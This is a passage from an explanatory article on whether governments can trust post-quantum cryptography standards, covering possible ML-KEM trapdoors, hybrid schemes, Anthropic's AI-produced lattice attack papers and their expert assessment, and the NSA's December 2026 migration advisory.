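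ML-KEM, designed mostly by academics outside the US government, has no fixed constant comparable to Dual EC's Q. The software generates a new public table of numbers for each key by hashing a fresh seed, which leaves no obvious place to hide a trapdoor value. If the NSA knows of a weakness in ML-KEM, it is probably in the mathematics, so others could find and exploit it too, as they could a weakness in the NIST curves.

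That makes a deliberate back door less likely, but a reviewer can choose a hybrid without settling whether one exists. Adding Curve25519 to the middle version of ML-KEM increases the first key message from 1,184 to 1,216 bytes, less than 3 per cent. The extra code can contain mistakes, and operators will eventually have to remove the old method. For most connections, these drawbacks look small compared with the damage if somebody breaks ML-KEM.

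### Anthropic's lattice papers

This dispute became more urgent on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic published four papers on lattices that it said an unreleased Claude model had largely produced. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature method, are secure only if certain lattice problems are hard to solve. Both use structured lattices, whose regular patterns make the software faster but may help an attacker.

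One paper describes a quantum algorithm that solves some structured lattice problems faster than any previous method, but only at very large sizes. Two invented formulas show how this can happen. Let n be the size of the problem, and suppose an old attack takes 2^(n/2) steps and a new one takes 2^(16(log₂ n)²):

| Size n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1024 |
| 1,024 | 2^512 | 2^1600 |
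| 4,096 | 2^2048 | 2^2304 |
| 8,192 | 2^4096 | 2^2704 |

The new attack succeeds easily at n = 8,192 but is useless at n = 256, the value that both ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. These schemes reach higher security levels by using more lattice components of the same size, which leaves n unchanged.

Anthropic had shared its results on 16 November with several outside cryptographers from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a body of 21 researchers. CIRG published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day as the papers. It estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards. Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits also concluded, in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026), that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography.

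The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the papers "a limited signal" that someone may later find weaknesses in structured lattices. The other three papers made the company more confident in unstructured lattices, which are less efficient. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether the improvements will matter at practical sizes.

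CIRG advises organisations to continue the move to post-quantum methods, because quantum computers could break the older ones with far fewer resources. It also recommends the highest security level each application can support, hybrids based on different kinds of mathematics, and systems that let operators replace a method quickly. It urges standards bodies to approve more varied designs, even if they are less efficient. These recommendations limit the harm from a flawed design, whether the flaw is accidental or planted.

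### The NSA's advisory of 2 December

Two days after Anthropic's release, the NSA told operators of American national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods. In a separate joint statement with two other US government bodies, it said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

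The agencies did not say which systems they were referring to. They may have meant only Anthropic's papers, but The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that several unnamed companies had made disclosures. CIRG mentions one other result, a slightly faster attack on structured lattices with ordinary computers, which builds on work by OpenAI. It is unclear whether this result was among the disclosures.

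Outsiders could only guess why the NSA urged a faster shift to post-quantum cryptography. In The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), the investor Nic Carter suggests that somebody may have found a faster way to break older encryption methods on ordinary computers, or that the NSA may be worried about lattices. The second explanation fits poorly with the fact that the NSA still recommends lattice-based standards.

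The NSA also gave reasons that anyone can assess. The agency warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* adds that some equipment is hard to update after purchase. These are good reasons to migrate, but they were already known and do not explain why the agency acted that week.

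Other endorsements add less assurance than they seem to. Google's *Supporting the U.S. government's guidance on post-quantum cryptography* includes a statement of support from eight companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Some of the companies may have seen the undisclosed results, but their statement contains no evidence that others could check. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards. Even members of Congress lacked the details. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that two of them had asked for a classified briefing just before Anthropic published its papers.

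### What a foreign government could check

A government that distrusts both the NSA and an American AI company can check some of these claims for itself:

| Claim | What the government could do |
|---|---|
| The new algorithm works as Anthropic describes | Recheck the formal proofs and read what they state |
| It is no practical threat to ML-KEM or ML-DSA | Have its own cryptographers repeat the cost estimate |
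| Anthropic tried to make it practical and failed | Try to improve the attack with its own experts and AI systems |
| Other discoveries affect systems now in use | Nothing, unless somebody publishes more |

Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that Anthropic published its main claims in Lean, so another government can run them through its own proof checkers. That would not settle how dangerous the algorithm is. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) notes that a formally verified proof does not necessarily establish the security implications people draw from it.

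The government could start from CIRG's assessment. CIRG's listed members serve in a personal capacity and work at institutions in several countries, but none work at a Chinese or Russian one. The mathematics behind the cost estimate is public, so experts in Beijing or Moscow can repeat the calculation. They should do so because CIRG used AI models to help produce the estimate.

Failed attacks are harder to assess. Anthropic says it could not turn the algorithm into a practical threat, but a reader cannot tell how hard it tried. CIRG has asked AI companies to report what they attempted, which systems withstood attack and how much effort they spent. With those records, another government could repeat some of the attempts and look for approaches the company missed.

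The NSA could also have given outsiders more evidence without publishing an attack. In spring 2026 Google announced a more efficient quantum attack on elliptic curve signatures but kept the details secret and published a zero-knowledge proof. In *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* (2026), a discussion on NIST's public mailing list, Marin Ivezic explains that others can use the proof to verify Google's claims without seeing the quantum circuits. Zero-knowledge proofs work for precise mathematical claims, such as the size of a circuit, but not for a general warning that some systems are at risk.

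A foreign government can act sensibly without knowing the NSA's reasons. The public case for replacing elliptic curves is strong enough on its own. Britain's NCSC has kept its timetable, with completion by 2035, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track*. Relying on structured lattices alone has much less support. A hybrid of ML-KEM and an elliptic curve would protect against a secret attack on either one, but not against attacks on both. If the government suspects that the undisclosed discoveries affect elliptic curves, it could add a third method of its own choosing, based on different mathematics.
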